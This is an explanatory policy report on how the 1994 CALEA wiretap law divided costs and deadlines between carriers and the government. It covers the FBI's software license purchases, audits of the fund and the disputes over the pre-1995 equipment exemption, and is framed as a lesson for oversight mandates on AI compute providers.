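# Who paid for CALEA and how long it took: cost reimbursement, deadlines and lessons for AI compute providers

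## What CALEA required and how it divided cost and time

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) is a United States federal law of October 25, 1994, that requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap them. Courts were already authorizing wiretaps under a 1968 statute, and CALEA did not expand that power. Congress authorized $500 million to modify equipment already in service, left the companies to pay for most of what they installed later, and gave them four years to comply. Proposals to build oversight functions into the cloud services and data centers that run large AI systems raise the same questions of cost and time, and many audits, regulatory orders and court rulings document how CALEA handled both.

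### Why the FBI asked for a law

When AT&T ran most of the American telephone system, someone could tap a telephone number simply by connecting a listening device to its circuit. After an antitrust settlement split up AT&T in 1984, its successors each bought new technology on their own schedules. Meanwhile, switches, the machines that route calls, were becoming computers. *Electronic Surveillance in a Digital Age* (1995), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that the digital share of the major companies' switches rose from nearly half in 1989 to 80 percent in 1993. The old method could miss calls forwarded to another line, and it didn't work on cellular phones, which had no line to attach a device to.

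Since 1970, courts had been able to order a telephone company to give whatever technical help a particular wiretap needed, with the police agency paying the company's reasonable expenses. But no court had ever decided whether a company also had to design its network with wiretaps in mind, according to *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), the House Judiciary Committee's report on the bill that became CALEA.

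FBI Director Louis Freeh told Congress in March 1994 that an informal survey had found 91 cases in which technology had kept police from fully carrying out a surveillance order. Some members doubted the problem was real, so the FBI asked police agencies again and reported 183 cases in April. In the largest group, 54 cases, cellular companies had run out of ports for simultaneous taps, which had little to do with digital switching. In another 33, police could not capture the dialed digits along with the audio. Speed dialing, voice dialing and call waiting accounted for 20 cases, and call forwarding for 10.

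The 183 cases were thin evidence for a national mandate. The FBI supplied the details in confidence, and the Committee printed neither dates nor a count of the wiretaps that had worked, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate. In *Electronic Surveillance* (1994), testimony for the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, Hazel Edwards found that police could still conduct most court-approved wiretaps, though they reported delayed investigations and orders they had not pursued. Edwards nonetheless saw a clear need for action. The telephone industry wavered on whether a law was needed. Roy Neel, president of the United States Telephone Association, conceded to senators in August 1994 that new services would probably cost the police their access "in a number of cases". A month later he was among the witnesses who questioned whether any law was necessary, according to *House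 Telecommunications Subcommittee Considers Digital Telephony Proposal* (1994), a hearing summary by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that also testified.

### What carriers had to be able to do

The core of the Act is section 103. The Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* boils it down to four things that a telecommunications carrier must be able to do once it receives a court order or other lawful authorization:

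1. isolate the target's communications quickly from everyone else's;
2. isolate the call-identifying information, meaning chiefly the numbers that the target dials and the numbers that call in, where the carrier can reasonably get at it;
3. deliver both to the police, who may be listening from somewhere other than the carrier's premises;
4. do all this without the target noticing and without exposing other customers' communications.

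These are *capability* requirements. Section 104 covers *capacity*, the number of interceptions a carrier can run at the same time. For example, a switch that can isolate a suspect's calls has the capability, but if it can handle only five interceptions at once, it lacks the capacity for ten orders. CALEA sets different reimbursement rules for each.

Congress kept the mandate narrow. CALEA covers common carriers, in practice telephone and cellular companies, and exempts "information services" such as email and internet access. Earlier FBI drafts would have covered every provider of electronic communications, which the Committee took to mean every business and institution in the country, and would have banned services that could not be tapped. Under CALEA, police cannot dictate the design of a network or veto a new feature. A carrier need not decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied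 the encryption and has the means to decrypt them. Only the carrier's staff can activate a wiretap inside its switching premises.

### Who did what

Congress assigned the government's duties under CALEA to the Attorney General, who delegated them to the FBI in February 1995, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006). The FBI therefore represented federal, state and local police. It had to estimate how many simultaneous wiretaps they would need, write the rules for reimbursing carriers, and spend the money based on police priorities.

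The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the independent agency that regulates telephone companies, could set technical standards if the industry produced none or if someone challenged the industry's version as deficient. It could also extend the deadline, and it decided whether compliance for newer equipment was "reasonably achievable". Carriers had the legal duty to comply, but they mostly did not make their own switches, so the Act also required manufacturers to supply the necessary features in reasonable time and at a reasonable charge. The Committee expected ordinary purchase contracts to ensure this. As a last resort, a court could order compliance and impose fines of up to $10,000 a day.

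So the FBI controlled the money and the list of what the police wanted, while the FCC controlled the timetable and made the final decisions on technical standards, subject to review by the courts. A carrier that wanted to comply still had to wait for its supplier.

### Who was to pay

Cost was the main subject of the House telecommunications subcommittee's hearing on September 13, 1994. By EFF's account, the industry wanted a permanent rule that carriers had to provide only what the government paid for. Its witnesses warned that compliance costs would slow innovation and argued that nobody could price wiretap features for technologies that had not been designed yet. The FBI answered that future costs would be minimal because engineers would address them at the design stage and the whole industry would share them. Jerry Berman of EFF also wanted the government to pay, but his reason was privacy.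 He argued that a carrier spending its own money might choose the cheapest solution even if that weakened its customers' privacy, while a public appropriation would keep surveillance spending visible.

Congress compromised by dividing costs according to the age of the equipment. The House Judiciary Committee presented public payment for retrofits as a way to ease the burden on companies that had to change facilities they had already built. It also took up the accountability argument. Money for wiretap features would pass through the normal appropriations process, with annual public reports on what the government had paid, and for capacity this would continue "in perpetuity". The Committee said less about why industry should pay after the transition. New equipment would have to meet standards that the industry had written, and a carrier could still deploy a service if compliance was not reasonable,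 given its cost relative to the service as a whole. Edwards's testimony offers the better economic argument, that police requirements should be cheaper to meet if manufacturers learn of them near the start of product development.

The payment rules now stand in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement orders* section and the sections on either side of it. By the Act's own section numbers, they work like this:

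| What the carrier must provide | Who pays by default | What happens if the government does not pay | Governing sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability on equipment installed or deployed on or before January 1, 1995 | The federal government, for all reasonable costs of modification | The equipment counts as compliant until the carrier replaces it, significantly upgrades it or otherwise makes a major modification | 109(a) and (d); 108(c)(3) |
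| Capability on equipment installed or deployed after January 1, 1995 | The carrier | The carrier must comply at its own expense, unless the FCC finds compliance not reasonably achievable; after such a finding, the carrier counts as compliant unless the government covers the additional cost | 109(b); 108(c)(2) |
| Capacity for simultaneous interceptions | The federal government | The carrier counts as meeting the capacity requirement, and no court can order more capacity than the government has agreed to reimburse | 104(e); 108(c)(1) |

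"Pays" slightly overstates the government's obligation in the first and third rows. The Committee described its bill as requiring the government to cover all reasonable retrofit costs, but under the enacted text the Attorney General "may, subject to the availability of appropriations, agree to pay". A carrier with a 1990 switch therefore had no right to payment from the Treasury, but nobody could make it modify the switch at its own expense until it replaced or substantially upgraded the switch.

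This serves carriers much better than the police. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in 1995 that if Congress appropriated too little, carriers would fully comply with the law while the police went without the technology, and each company would replace its old equipment according to its own business plans. It expected "islands of capability" among areas that still ran on older switches.

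### Two dates, and a standard that came late

The cost cutoff, January 1, 1995, determines who pays to modify a given piece of equipment. The Committee's version of the bill had set the cutoff at enactment, and the final text made it about ten weeks later. Carriers had to have the section 103 capabilities by October 25, 1998, four years after enactment, though the Inspector General's audits give the date as October 28.

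The gap between the dates matters most for equipment that carriers installed during it. A carrier that bought a switch in the summer of 1995 was already responsible for making it tappable, although neither the carrier nor the manufacturer yet had an agreed specification to build to.

Capacity had a separate deadline. The Attorney General had a year from enactment to publish the capacity requirements, and carriers then had until three years after publication or the 1998 date, whichever was later, to meet them. For capability, a carrier could ask the FCC for up to two more years if the available technology did not allow compliance in time, and carriers used this provision repeatedly.

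The four-year deadline was tight from the start. According to the Congressional Research Service, FBI officials expected to need about a year to agree on a technical standard, and consultants thought the industry would need three more to design, build and deploy the equipment. That left no time for a dispute.

Under section 107, a carrier that meets a published industry standard counts as compliant, so the content of the standard determined what the police would get. The industry published its standard, the J-Standard, in December 1997. It left out nine features that the FBI wanted, including the voices of people on hold in a suspect's conference call and the digits a suspect dials after a call connects. This "punch list" went to the FCC in March 1998. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement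 Act* (2004), the FCC required six of the nine in August 1999, an appeals court sent four of those back, and the FCC reaffirmed all six in April 2002.

### What people thought it would cost

According to the same 2004 audit, before enactment the industry estimated the cost of compliance at $3 billion to $5 billion, and the FBI Director estimated it at $500 million to $1 billion. Edwards told Congress that a precise estimate was "virtually impossible", but cited industry estimates of $15,000 to about $100,000 to upgrade a switch and said the country had roughly 20,000 landline switches. Multiplying these figures gives $300 million to $2 billion for landline switches alone, without cellular or other costs. Edwards's own range for the total was "hundreds of millions to billions of dollars".

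In an estimate printed with the Committee's report, the Congressional Budget Office expected the government to spend the whole $500 million by the end of fiscal 1997 and then about $100 million a year in 1998 and 1999. It called the later figures very uncertain because nobody yet knew what the technical solutions would be. The Committee's bill allowed for that uncertainty by authorizing "such sums as are necessary" in later years, and the Senate bill had a similar clause. The enacted law has no such clause and authorizes a total of $500 million for fiscal years 1995 through 1998, to remain available until spent.

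The Office of Technology Assessment called the $500 million a compromise among widely ranging estimates from industry and law enforcement. If so, the compromise was lopsided, since the figure was at the bottom of the FBI Director's own range. The Office also found that the two sides had generally not done formal engineering cost analyses. No one could have produced a reliable estimate in 1994, because the cost depended on how many simultaneous wiretaps each carrier would have to support. The Attorney General's notice of those capacity requirements was not due until October 1995, one year into the four-year period carriers had to comply.

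## The $500 million fund and what it bought

CALEA authorized $500 million, but an authorization only sets a ceiling on spending. Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriations law, and it did not do so for almost two years. The Justice Department's 1995 budget contained nothing for carriers because Congress had approved it before CALEA became law, according to *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, the first annual report that the Act required.

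### When the money arrived

The FBI was not ready to spend anything in those years. By April 1996, nearly a year and a half into the four years that carriers had to comply, it had not finished its list of requirements, sent it to carriers or paid anyone, according to GAO's *Status of CALEA Implementation* (1996). GAO did not learn when payments would begin, because the FBI did not know how much work the networks needed, how long it would take to review proposals and award contracts, or when it would have funds.

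Congress created the Telecommunications Carrier Compliance Fund on September 30, 1996, with a first appropriation of $60 million. It also let law enforcement and intelligence agencies transfer leftover money into the fund, and it set no date by which the FBI had to spend the balance. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General listed every deposit in its 2008 audit:

| Fiscal year | Source | Amount |
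|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Direct appropriation | $60,000,000 |
| 1997 | Justice Department Working Capital Fund | $40,000,000 |
| 1997 | Postal Inspection Service | $1,000,000 |
| 1997 | Customs Service | $1,580,270 |
| 2000 | Direct appropriation | $15,000,000 |
| 2000 | Supplemental appropriation | $181,000,000 |
| 2001 | Direct appropriation | $200,976,876 |
| | **Total** | **$499,557,146** |

About four fifths of this, $397 million, came from the appropriations for fiscal 2000 and 2001. Fiscal 2000 began in October 1999, a year after both the original compliance deadline and the end of the period for which CALEA had authorized money. The Congressional Budget Office had expected the whole sum to be spent by the end of fiscal 1997, but by then the fund had received $102.6 million and the FBI had signed no license agreements.

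The late appropriations probably caused little of the early delay. The FBI didn't sign its first license agreement until September 1999, so for two years it had $100 million but nothing to spend it on. The FCC extended the deadline in September 1998 on the grounds that no available technology met even the industry's own standard. Congress was also waiting for the FBI. In an internal memorandum of June 1999, FBI officials noted that appropriators had publicly offered more money if the government could show progress. Money became the constraint later, once the software existed and carriers had to deploy it.

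### The rules for paying carriers

The FBI originally planned to reimburse carriers one at a time. It published the procedure in March 1997 in *Implementation of Section 109 of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. The FBI would choose the equipment it wanted modified, considering where police had run wiretaps, what features the equipment offered and how soon the carrier was likely to replace it. It would then ask the carrier for a proposal. The carrier would return a line-by-line cost estimate, and the two sides would negotiate a "cooperative agreement" before work started.

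The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cost Recovery Regulations, Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994* (1997), which remain in force, allow the government to reimburse a cost only if it agreed to do so before the carrier incurred it. The FBI pointed out that federal law forbids officials to commit more than Congress has appropriated. With a $500 million ceiling, it wanted to know the price of each modification before deciding whether the benefit to public safety was worth it. It also told carriers that they did not have to spend their own money on eligible modifications while they waited for an agreement.

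Once there was an agreement, the Code of Federal Regulations limited what a carrier could recover:

- The cost had to be directly associated with the modification. Installation, testing and immediate supervision qualified. Legal work, accounting, procurement, marketing, depreciation and routine maintenance did not.
- If a modification had some other use, the government paid only the incremental cost of making it suitable for wiretaps. Suppose a carrier needed a $40,000 processor for its own purposes and a $50,000 one to run wiretaps as well. It could recover $10,000.
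- The carrier had to prove that the cost was reasonable, meaning no higher than a prudent business would pay in a competitive market.

A carrier also bore any extra cost of missing the agreed schedule. These rules sensibly protected taxpayers but gave carriers little reason to hurry. A carrier that completed the process would still pay its own lawyers and accountants, while one that never reached an agreement counted as compliant for its older equipment at no expense.

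### Why the FBI bought software instead

By March 2002, five years after publishing these rules, the FBI had not reimbursed any carrier for modifying its network. It had committed nearly $400 million to software licenses.

A handful of manufacturers made the carriers' switches, and each had to write the wiretap software for its own models. A carrier would need a *right-to-use license* to run that software. The FBI expected these license fees to be the largest cost it would have to reimburse. It could pay each carrier's fee separately, or pay each manufacturer once for a license covering every carrier in the country that used its equipment.

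The second approach promised a volume discount. It also addressed carriers' weak incentive to bargain over fees they expected the government to cover. The FBI's general counsel made a similar argument in February 1999, writing that a nationwide purchase would reduce manufacturers' opportunity to make large profits from carriers that would then bill the government. RCR Wireless' *DOJ to Provide CALEA-Compliant Solution*, a trade press report, quotes Attorney General Janet Reno telling a congressional panel that the Justice Department would supply the software to carriers "at no charge".

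The law that created the fund listed manufacturers among the businesses it could pay, but according to the Inspector General's 2002 audit, CALEA allowed the FBI to reimburse only carriers. A carrier therefore had to be a party to each purchase. In the first agreement, signed on September 10, 1999, the telephone company Ameritech acquired a software license from the Canadian manufacturer Nortel. Nortel promised to give the software to every American carrier using its equipment once it received the full fee. The FBI initially limited its liability to $20 million, the price for two software releases on one of Nortel's landline systems. In December 1999, the FBI made a similar agreement with Nortel and the cellular company AirTouch, and paid $26 million.

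The purchases also changed who paid for newer equipment. Nortel's fee officially covered equipment installed by January 1, 1995, but carriers could also use the software on later switches, which CALEA expected them to make compliant at their own expense. In a June 1999 memorandum, FBI officials warned that the industry might portray the deal as a "de facto shifting" of the 1995 cutoff.

For software, the FBI's purchases largely removed the distinction between switches from before the cutoff and those from after it. Figures the FBI gave the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General for its 2004 audit show the software installed on 7,927 switches, of which 3,038 (38 percent) dated from after the cutoff.

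### What the licenses cost

The manufacturers first asked for $734 million, far more than the whole fund, and the FBI negotiated this down to about $447 million. The Inspector General did not itemize the final figure, but it matches the combined price of the basic licenses, which the Inspector General had listed by manufacturer in 2002, and the licenses the FBI then bought for "dial-out" software. This software sends an intercepted call to the police over ordinary telephone lines. Without it, police generally needed special lines from the carrier's equipment to their listening post, and had to order them weeks or months ahead.

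| Manufacturer | Basic license, $ million | Dial-out license, $ million | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent | 170 | 19.6 | 189.6 |
| Nortel | 102 | 10.7 | 112.7 |
| Siemens | 40 | 19.8 | 59.8 |
| Motorola | 55 | – | 55.0 |
| AG Communications | 30 | – | 30.0 |
| **Total** | **397** | **50.1** | **447.1** |

These five companies accounted for more than 90 percent of the telecommunications equipment lines in the United States.

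The auditors often give the total as "about $450 million", partly because they rounded and partly because they counted slightly different things. In November 2003 the fund's accounts showed $441.4 million paid and another $8.7 million committed, for a total of $450.0 million. That includes $2.2 million for a carrier, Qwest, which accounts for most of the gap between the two totals. By the end of 2007 the license spending alone had reached $451.7 million. The extra $4 million or so was probably for one more dial-out license, which the FBI had said in 2003 that it wanted. A Justice Department budget summary, *Telecommunications Carrier Compliance Fund*, shows $5.04 million in new commitments for fiscal 2004.

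The price of the basic software did not depend on the outcome of the dispute over the FBI's "punch list" of extra features. Nortel agreed not to adjust its price to the FCC's final decision. RCR Wireless reported that Lucent's $110 million for its main landline switch, the 5ESS, covered both the industry standard and the four features still in dispute. The government used these contracts to argue that adding the features did not make upgrading a switch more expensive. But the contracts show only that the manufacturers charged a single price, not what each feature cost them to develop, and Nortel, at least, would not provide adequate data on those costs.

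### Why the auditors would not judge the price

CALEA required regular audits of whether the payments were reasonable and cost-effective. In 2000, the Inspector General declined to give an opinion on the license prices, and declined again in each later audit through 2008.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General documented the Nortel purchase in the most detail. Nortel first asked for $207 million, then $179.3 million, then $143.8 million, and finally $101.8 million. The FBI's contract auditors could not check the last offer by the usual methods. Nortel refused to supply its cost data in adequate form, the auditors could not make a comparison with similar products, and the software had no sales history because Nortel had never sold it. That left the government's own estimate of what development should cost, which was $47.2 million at first and $36 million after the FBI assumed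 some savings across Nortel's product lines. With the 20 percent the FBI added for profit, the lower estimate came to $43.2 million, less than half of Nortel's final offer.

FBI officials then argued for the purchase in the June 1999 memorandum. They found large savings by comparing the offer with prices that Nortel said it would charge on the open market but that nobody had paid. A separate FBI analysis, which officials left out of the memorandum, put a reasonable price at $25,000 for a landline system and $45,000 for a cellular one. Multiplying those prices by the number of older Nortel systems gave $101.7 million, within $100,000 of the final offer. This close match would be reassuring if the FBI had derived the unit prices independently of the offer, but the audit gives no basis for those prices.

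The memorandum also made arguments that had little to do with price. Some members of Congress wanted to move the money to other programs, and Nortel's offer was the only current way to commit it. Free software might also speed up deployment and would relieve small carriers. The director of the FBI's Finance Division was not persuaded. An addendum from the director referred to an "apparent large gross profit" and concluded, "I cannot make a determination of reasonable charge for the Nortel offer." The addendum recommended telling Congress and the White House budget office if the purchase went ahead. The FBI Director approved the purchase.

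The Assistant Attorney General for Administration defended the decision, saying the FBI had used the best information it could get and reached its conclusion in good faith. The government normally asks a seller for cost data when it cannot rely on competition, but the law did not require Nortel to provide any because Congress had exempted these purchases from the federal procurement rules. The Assistant Attorney General also stressed that the Inspector General had found only that nobody could audit the price, not that it was unreasonable.

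The available evidence suggests that the FBI paid well above cost. Nortel was the only company that could realistically modify its own switches, and it knew that the FBI was under pressure to spend. But Nortel also accepted the risk that the FCC would require more features, and it gave up the chance to charge carriers for newer equipment. It is doubtful that separate purchases by hundreds of carriers would have cost less. CALEA required manufacturers to charge a reasonable price, but that requirement gave the FBI no right to see the figures that would show whether they did. Under the cost rules, carriers seeking reimbursement had to provide a detailed breakdown, but about 90 percent of the fund went to license fees that the FBI could not check in this way.

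### Licenses did not turn the software on

A license gave a carrier permission to use the wiretap software. To make the software work, the carrier still had to activate it on each switch, set up procedures for running wiretaps, write security policies and in some cases add hardware. In a legal opinion of September 1, 2000, while the FBI was buying the licenses, its Office of General Counsel warned that the agreements did not guarantee working wiretaps and that Congress would have to authorize and appropriate more money to deploy the software fully.

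In early 2000 the FBI expected to use up the $500 million authorization, spending about $400 million on licenses and $100 million on deployment by carriers. It put the full cost at $749 million and planned to leave out places where police had rarely or never run a wiretap. By the end of 2001 it had $102 million left and a list of about 6,000 priority locations. It told the Inspector General that each $100 million would cover about 1,500 of them, or roughly $67,000 a location. It then spent half of the remaining money on the dial-out licenses.

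By late 2003 carriers had installed the software on 7,927 of the 16,793 switches in the FBI's figures. Basic license fees averaged about $50,000 for each switch that had it. Most of the software on landline switches was not activated.

GTE, SBC and Verizon submitted proposals whose estimated costs together exceeded everything Congress had authorized for CALEA. GTE submitted its proposal in February 1999, SBC in September 2000 and Verizon in June 2001, with a revised version in July 2002. The Inspector General disclosed the comparison in the public version of the 2004 audit but removed the amounts. GTE made its estimate before the FBI bought any licenses, so part of the total was for software the FBI later supplied free. The SBC and Verizon estimates already allowed for the free software. The FBI considered all of the proposals exorbitant and signed none.

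The FBI's one early agreement with a carrier came out of the security preparations for the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the FBI asked Qwest to make 29 switches in the area ready for wiretaps, and Qwest finished in time. The FBI signed the $6.2 million agreement on February 28, after the work was done, although its own rules called for an agreement first. Only $2.2 million came from the compliance fund. The other $4 million was counterterrorism money, which the FBI used for equipment installed after the 1995 cutoff. In total, the FBI paid about $214,000 per switch.

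In December 2003 the FBI estimated that it needed another $254 million, mostly to activate the highest-priority switches and add new features such as locating cellular phones. It had about $50 million, leaving it $204 million short. The Justice Department's budget summary shows no appropriation for the fund in fiscal 2005 and no request for 2006. The FBI had never estimated what the capacity for simultaneous wiretaps would cost, although CALEA made the government responsible for that expense too. The final accounts show no separate spending on capacity.

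### The last payments

The FBI decided to spend the remaining money on older landline switches and opened negotiations with Verizon, BellSouth, Qwest and SBC, four large regional telephone companies. It estimated that agreements with all four would make about 90 percent of the country's landline switches compliant.

Two of the negotiations succeeded. In September 2005 one carrier accepted $2.9 million for 1,158 switches, an average of $2,530 each, and another accepted $1.6 million for 667 switches, or $2,410 each. Both prices included dial-out. The Inspector General's 2006 audit does not name the carriers, but the amounts match the payments to Verizon and BellSouth, respectively, in the 2008 audit. The third negotiation stalled because of staff turnover at the carrier. The fourth carrier, which must have been either Qwest or SBC, first proposed $170 million. FBI officials called this completely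 unjustified and broke off talks. At Verizon's price, $170 million would have activated about 67,000 switches, more than four times the number of landline switches the FBI had counted nationwide.

Verizon's price was so much lower partly because the FBI refused to pay for much of what Verizon wanted. Verizon's first estimate covered its whole landline network and included management and labor. The FBI ruled out some items as unrecoverable under CALEA, and Verizon reduced its estimate. In October 2004 the FBI's Finance Division audited the new figure and found it still overstated. It recommended paying for training, security changes, testing and the direct cost of deployment on three major types of switch, but not for other operating and support costs. The FBI divided the approved total by the number of switches to get a fixed price for each. BellSouth then accepted similar terms without long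 negotiations. The $2,500 the government paid to activate each switch was therefore probably less than the carriers spent.

Even so, the FBI's planning figure of $67,000 a location looks much too high, unless a typical location had dozens of switches. The Olympics work cost over 80 times as much per switch as these agreements, though it was a rush job that also involved planning how to deliver the intercepted calls. Nobody had a reliable price for activation until the FBI examined one carrier's costs in detail, and by then the bureau had spent nine tenths of the fund.

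Verizon and BellSouth listed each activated switch on their invoices and certified that it had the required capabilities. The FBI relied on their certification and did not test the switches. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General confirmed the numbers with the companies but could not find out how often police used the switches, because the carriers did not record wiretaps by switch. The office gave no opinion on whether the $4.5 million was a reasonable price, because the FBI had no independent cost data or competing estimates. The last $96,878 went to Qwest for testing, including $33,383 for tests on the Olympics switches.

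This is the final account that the Inspector General published in March 2008, in millions of dollars:

| Use of the fund, 1997–2007 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software licenses | 451.7 | 90% |
| Deployment, activation and testing by carriers | 7.5 | 2% |
| Withdrawn by Congress in 2007 | 40.3 | 8% |

The license figure includes a late-payment penalty of about $5,000 that the FBI could not explain. The table leaves out the FBI's own costs. According to the Inspector General, by 2006 the FBI had spent about $93 million on administering CALEA, mostly on outside technical experts, and more than $40 million on improvised tools for switches where the carrier had no CALEA solution.

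Congress took back nearly all of the remaining money. Section 20920 of Public Law 110-5 canceled $39 million of the fund's uncommitted balance. The Inspector General attributes the 2007 withdrawals to this law and Public Law 110-161, which would account for the other $1.3 million withdrawn. That left $5,037, which the Justice Department planned to move to its Working Capital Fund before closing the account.

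The withdrawal ended the FBI's plans for agreements with more landline carriers. At Verizon's price, activating all 11,742 older landline switches in the FBI's figures would have cost about $30 million, less than Congress took back. Money alone would not have been enough, because fewer than half of those switches had the software installed and two of the four carriers had not agreed to any price. It was also unclear whether police still needed the switches activated. In 2006 the Inspector General had advised the FBI to reconsider spending more on landline switches, since almost 90 percent of wiretaps were by then on wireless systems.

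## Equipment installed before 1995, exempt until paid for or replaced

CALEA exempted equipment in service by January 1, 1995, so carriers that never activated the FBI's free software on their older switches were mostly within the law. The exemption's scope depended on a few phrases that the Act does not define, and the industry and the FBI disputed their meaning for years.

### How a switch stayed exempt

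The exemption comes from two provisions now in the U.S. Code. Section 109 governs payment, and section 108 limits what a court can order. For a switch in service on the cutoff date, they work like this:

1. The carrier asks the FBI, acting for the Attorney General, to pay for the modification.
2. If the FBI agrees to pay all reasonable costs directly associated with the work, the exemption ends and a court can order the carrier to do it. The court must first find that police have no reasonable alternative, such as another carrier's facilities, and that available technology makes compliance reasonably achievable.
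3. If the FBI does not agree, the switch counts as compliant under section 109(d), and section 108(c)(3) bars a court from ordering the carrier to modify it.
4. This protection lasts until the switch "is replaced or significantly upgraded or otherwise undergoes major modification". The carrier then has the same duties as for newer equipment, whose costs, the FCC concluded in 2006, carriers generally have to bear.

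Section 109(d) covers only a carrier that "has requested payment", a condition that section 108(c)(3) lacks. A carrier that never asked for money therefore had a weaker claim to be compliant, but no court could make it modify the switch. The difference seems to have mattered little. When the FCC extended the compliance deadline in September 1998, it treated old equipment as compliant unless the Attorney General agreed to pay, according to the Justice Department Inspector General's 2004 audit.

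Few carriers used the formal claims process. The FBI's *CALEA Cost Recovery Regulations; Section 610 Review* (2008) reported 84 claims since the bureau issued its cost rules, many of them for installments under the nationwide license agreements. Small companies made up about 90 percent of the more than 5,000 carriers subject to CALEA but submitted only three claims, totaling $24,000.

Buying those licenses did not end the exemption either, because the FBI had to agree to pay *all* reasonable costs and the licenses did not cover installation or activation. On a plain reading of section 109(d), a carrier could accept the free software for a 1990 switch, leave it turned off and remain compliant.

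### What "installed or deployed" meant

The exemption covers equipment "installed or deployed" by the cutoff date. Under the definition the FBI adopted in March 1997, which is still in the Code of Federal Regulations, equipment qualifies only if it was operating on a specific switching system and available to the carrier's customers. The industry argued that "deployed" had to mean something different from "installed", and took it to mean commercially available. On that view, a carrier could claim the exemption for a switch it bought in 1997 if the manufacturer was already selling the model in 1994.

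The Cellular Telecommunications Industry Association and the Personal Communications Industry Association sued in April 1998. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* gives the example of a carrier that installed one switch on January 1, 1995, and an identical one the next day, where only the first was exempt. A switch that was in storage, or that the carrier had already contracted to buy, did not qualify for the exemption.

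The associations' better argument was about competition. A company entering a market in 1995 would have to pay for a wiretap solution for the same type of switch its established competitor already used. The competitor would pay nothing and could then benefit from the newcomer's development work. The associations pointed to GSM, a digital cellular technology that 36 networks in 22 countries were using by 1993. The FBI had told the industry that American GSM carriers would get no reimbursement. RCR Wireless' *ASSOCIATIONS SAY CALEA SUIT IS THE WILL OF THE PEOPLE* reports that the associations also objected on behalf of older cellular companies that had switched to digital technology after the cutoff.

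In a notice published the day after the suit, the FBI replied that CALEA also uses the phrase where it requires a carrier that "has installed or deployed" a modification to submit a claim for payment. Congress was unlikely to have wanted carriers to bill the government for products that were merely on the market or sitting in a warehouse.

The United States Telecom Association, which represents telephone companies, brought its own case, and the court combined the two, according to RCR Wireless' *NEVER-ENDING CALEA FIGHT CONTINUES IN COURT, AT FCC*. In August 2000 the federal district court in Washington upheld the FBI's definition.

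The FBI had the better reading of the text. Under the industry's reading, the number of exempt switches could have kept growing for years after the cutoff, as carriers bought more of the old models. The complaint about competition was still fair, but the FBI's software purchases largely resolved it, since newcomers could use the free software too.

The industry also asked Congress for a later cutoff date. Personal communications services, a new kind of mobile telephone service, did not exist in January 1995, so the companies offering them had no equipment to exempt. Gregson (1998), in *INDUSTRY URGES FBI TO CHANGE CALEA DEFINITIONS*, reported that the House had voted on June 22 to move the cutoff to October 1, 2000, but that the Senate was unlikely to take up the bill. The cutoff in the statute is still January 1, 1995.

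### What ended the exemption

The second dispute was over what counted as a significant upgrade. The FBI asked the industry for suggestions in November 1996 and published its own proposal in April 1998.

The FBI had first considered a cost threshold, under which a project would count as significant if it cost at least 20 percent of the value of the switching equipment in service. It borrowed the figure from an accounting rule on when a shareholding gives an investor significant influence, and from the one-fifth limit on foreign ownership of companies with radio licenses. It dropped the idea because a carrier could spend that much without affecting wiretaps, and because nobody could say whether the 20 percent should apply to a feature, a switch or a whole network. Technical definitions also failed because each was ambiguous for some type of equipment.

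The FBI settled on defining a significant upgrade as any change that impeded wiretaps. For work completed by October 25, 1998, the change also had to be fundamental or substantial. Changes required by statute did not count.

The Cellular Telecommunications Industry Association wanted "impede" to mean that police could not get the content of a communication. Nearly every company or association that commented argued that a carrier could not include a wiretap solution in an upgrade if none existed.

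The FBI accepted the second point and started over. Under its new proposal in the Federal Register (2001), a carrier significantly upgraded a switch if it activated, added or improved a feature and three conditions held:

- The change "hampers" the delivery of intercepted communications or call-identifying information to police, and the carrier does not fix the problem at its own expense within a reasonable time.
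- Compliant technology was reasonably available when the carrier made the change, or should have been. The FBI generally intended to use December 31, 1999, as the date by which it should have been.
- No statute, regulation or administrative order required the change.

The FBI also defined "replaced", which it had earlier thought too clear to need a definition. Any substitution of new or used equipment would count once compliant technology was available, unless the substitute was itself an exempt pre-1995 switch. The proposal had 27 examples, including these:

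| What the carrier does to an exempt switch | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|
| Repairs it and leaves it in place | Continues |
| Changes its capacity | Continues |
| Corrects a Year 2000 software fault | Continues |
| Makes a change that forces police to tap at the central office instead of on the customer's line | Continues |
| Turns on a dormant call-forwarding feature | Can end |
| Makes an improvement that intermittently garbles call-identifying information | Ends unless the carrier fixes the problem |

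In the examples, 24 hours was a reasonable time for a repair if police reported the problem while trying to start a wiretap, and 72 hours if the carrier found it. The FBI stressed that these were not fixed limits.

This test was more workable than the 1998 version, but it had an odd result. A carrier could make an expensive upgrade and keep its exemption as long as wiretaps worked no worse than before, even though a major upgrade would often be a convenient time to add the missing capabilities. Yet a minor new feature could end the exemption if it interfered with the data going to police, and the FBI described the threshold for interference as "quite low".

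The FBI never adopted either definition, and in July 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations still did not define "replaced" or "significantly upgraded". In its 2008 review, the FBI recommended keeping the cost rules unchanged. It also said it had received no complaints about the rules since adopting them, which is hard to reconcile with the lawsuit over "installed or deployed".

A carrier planning a software upgrade in 2002 therefore had no binding rule for determining whether it would lose its exemption. If the FBI disagreed with the carrier's judgment, a court would have had to interpret the statute without such a rule.

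### The parallel rule for capacity

The rule for capacity, the number of simultaneous interceptions a system can handle, is similar but has no 1995 cutoff. After the FBI publishes a notice of how much capacity police need, each carrier has 180 days to list the systems that fall short. The carrier then counts as compliant until the FBI agrees to pay for modifying those systems.

The FBI published its notice in March 1998, and the United States Telecom Association challenged it. The district court sided with the FBI on every issue. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the association on every issue except money.

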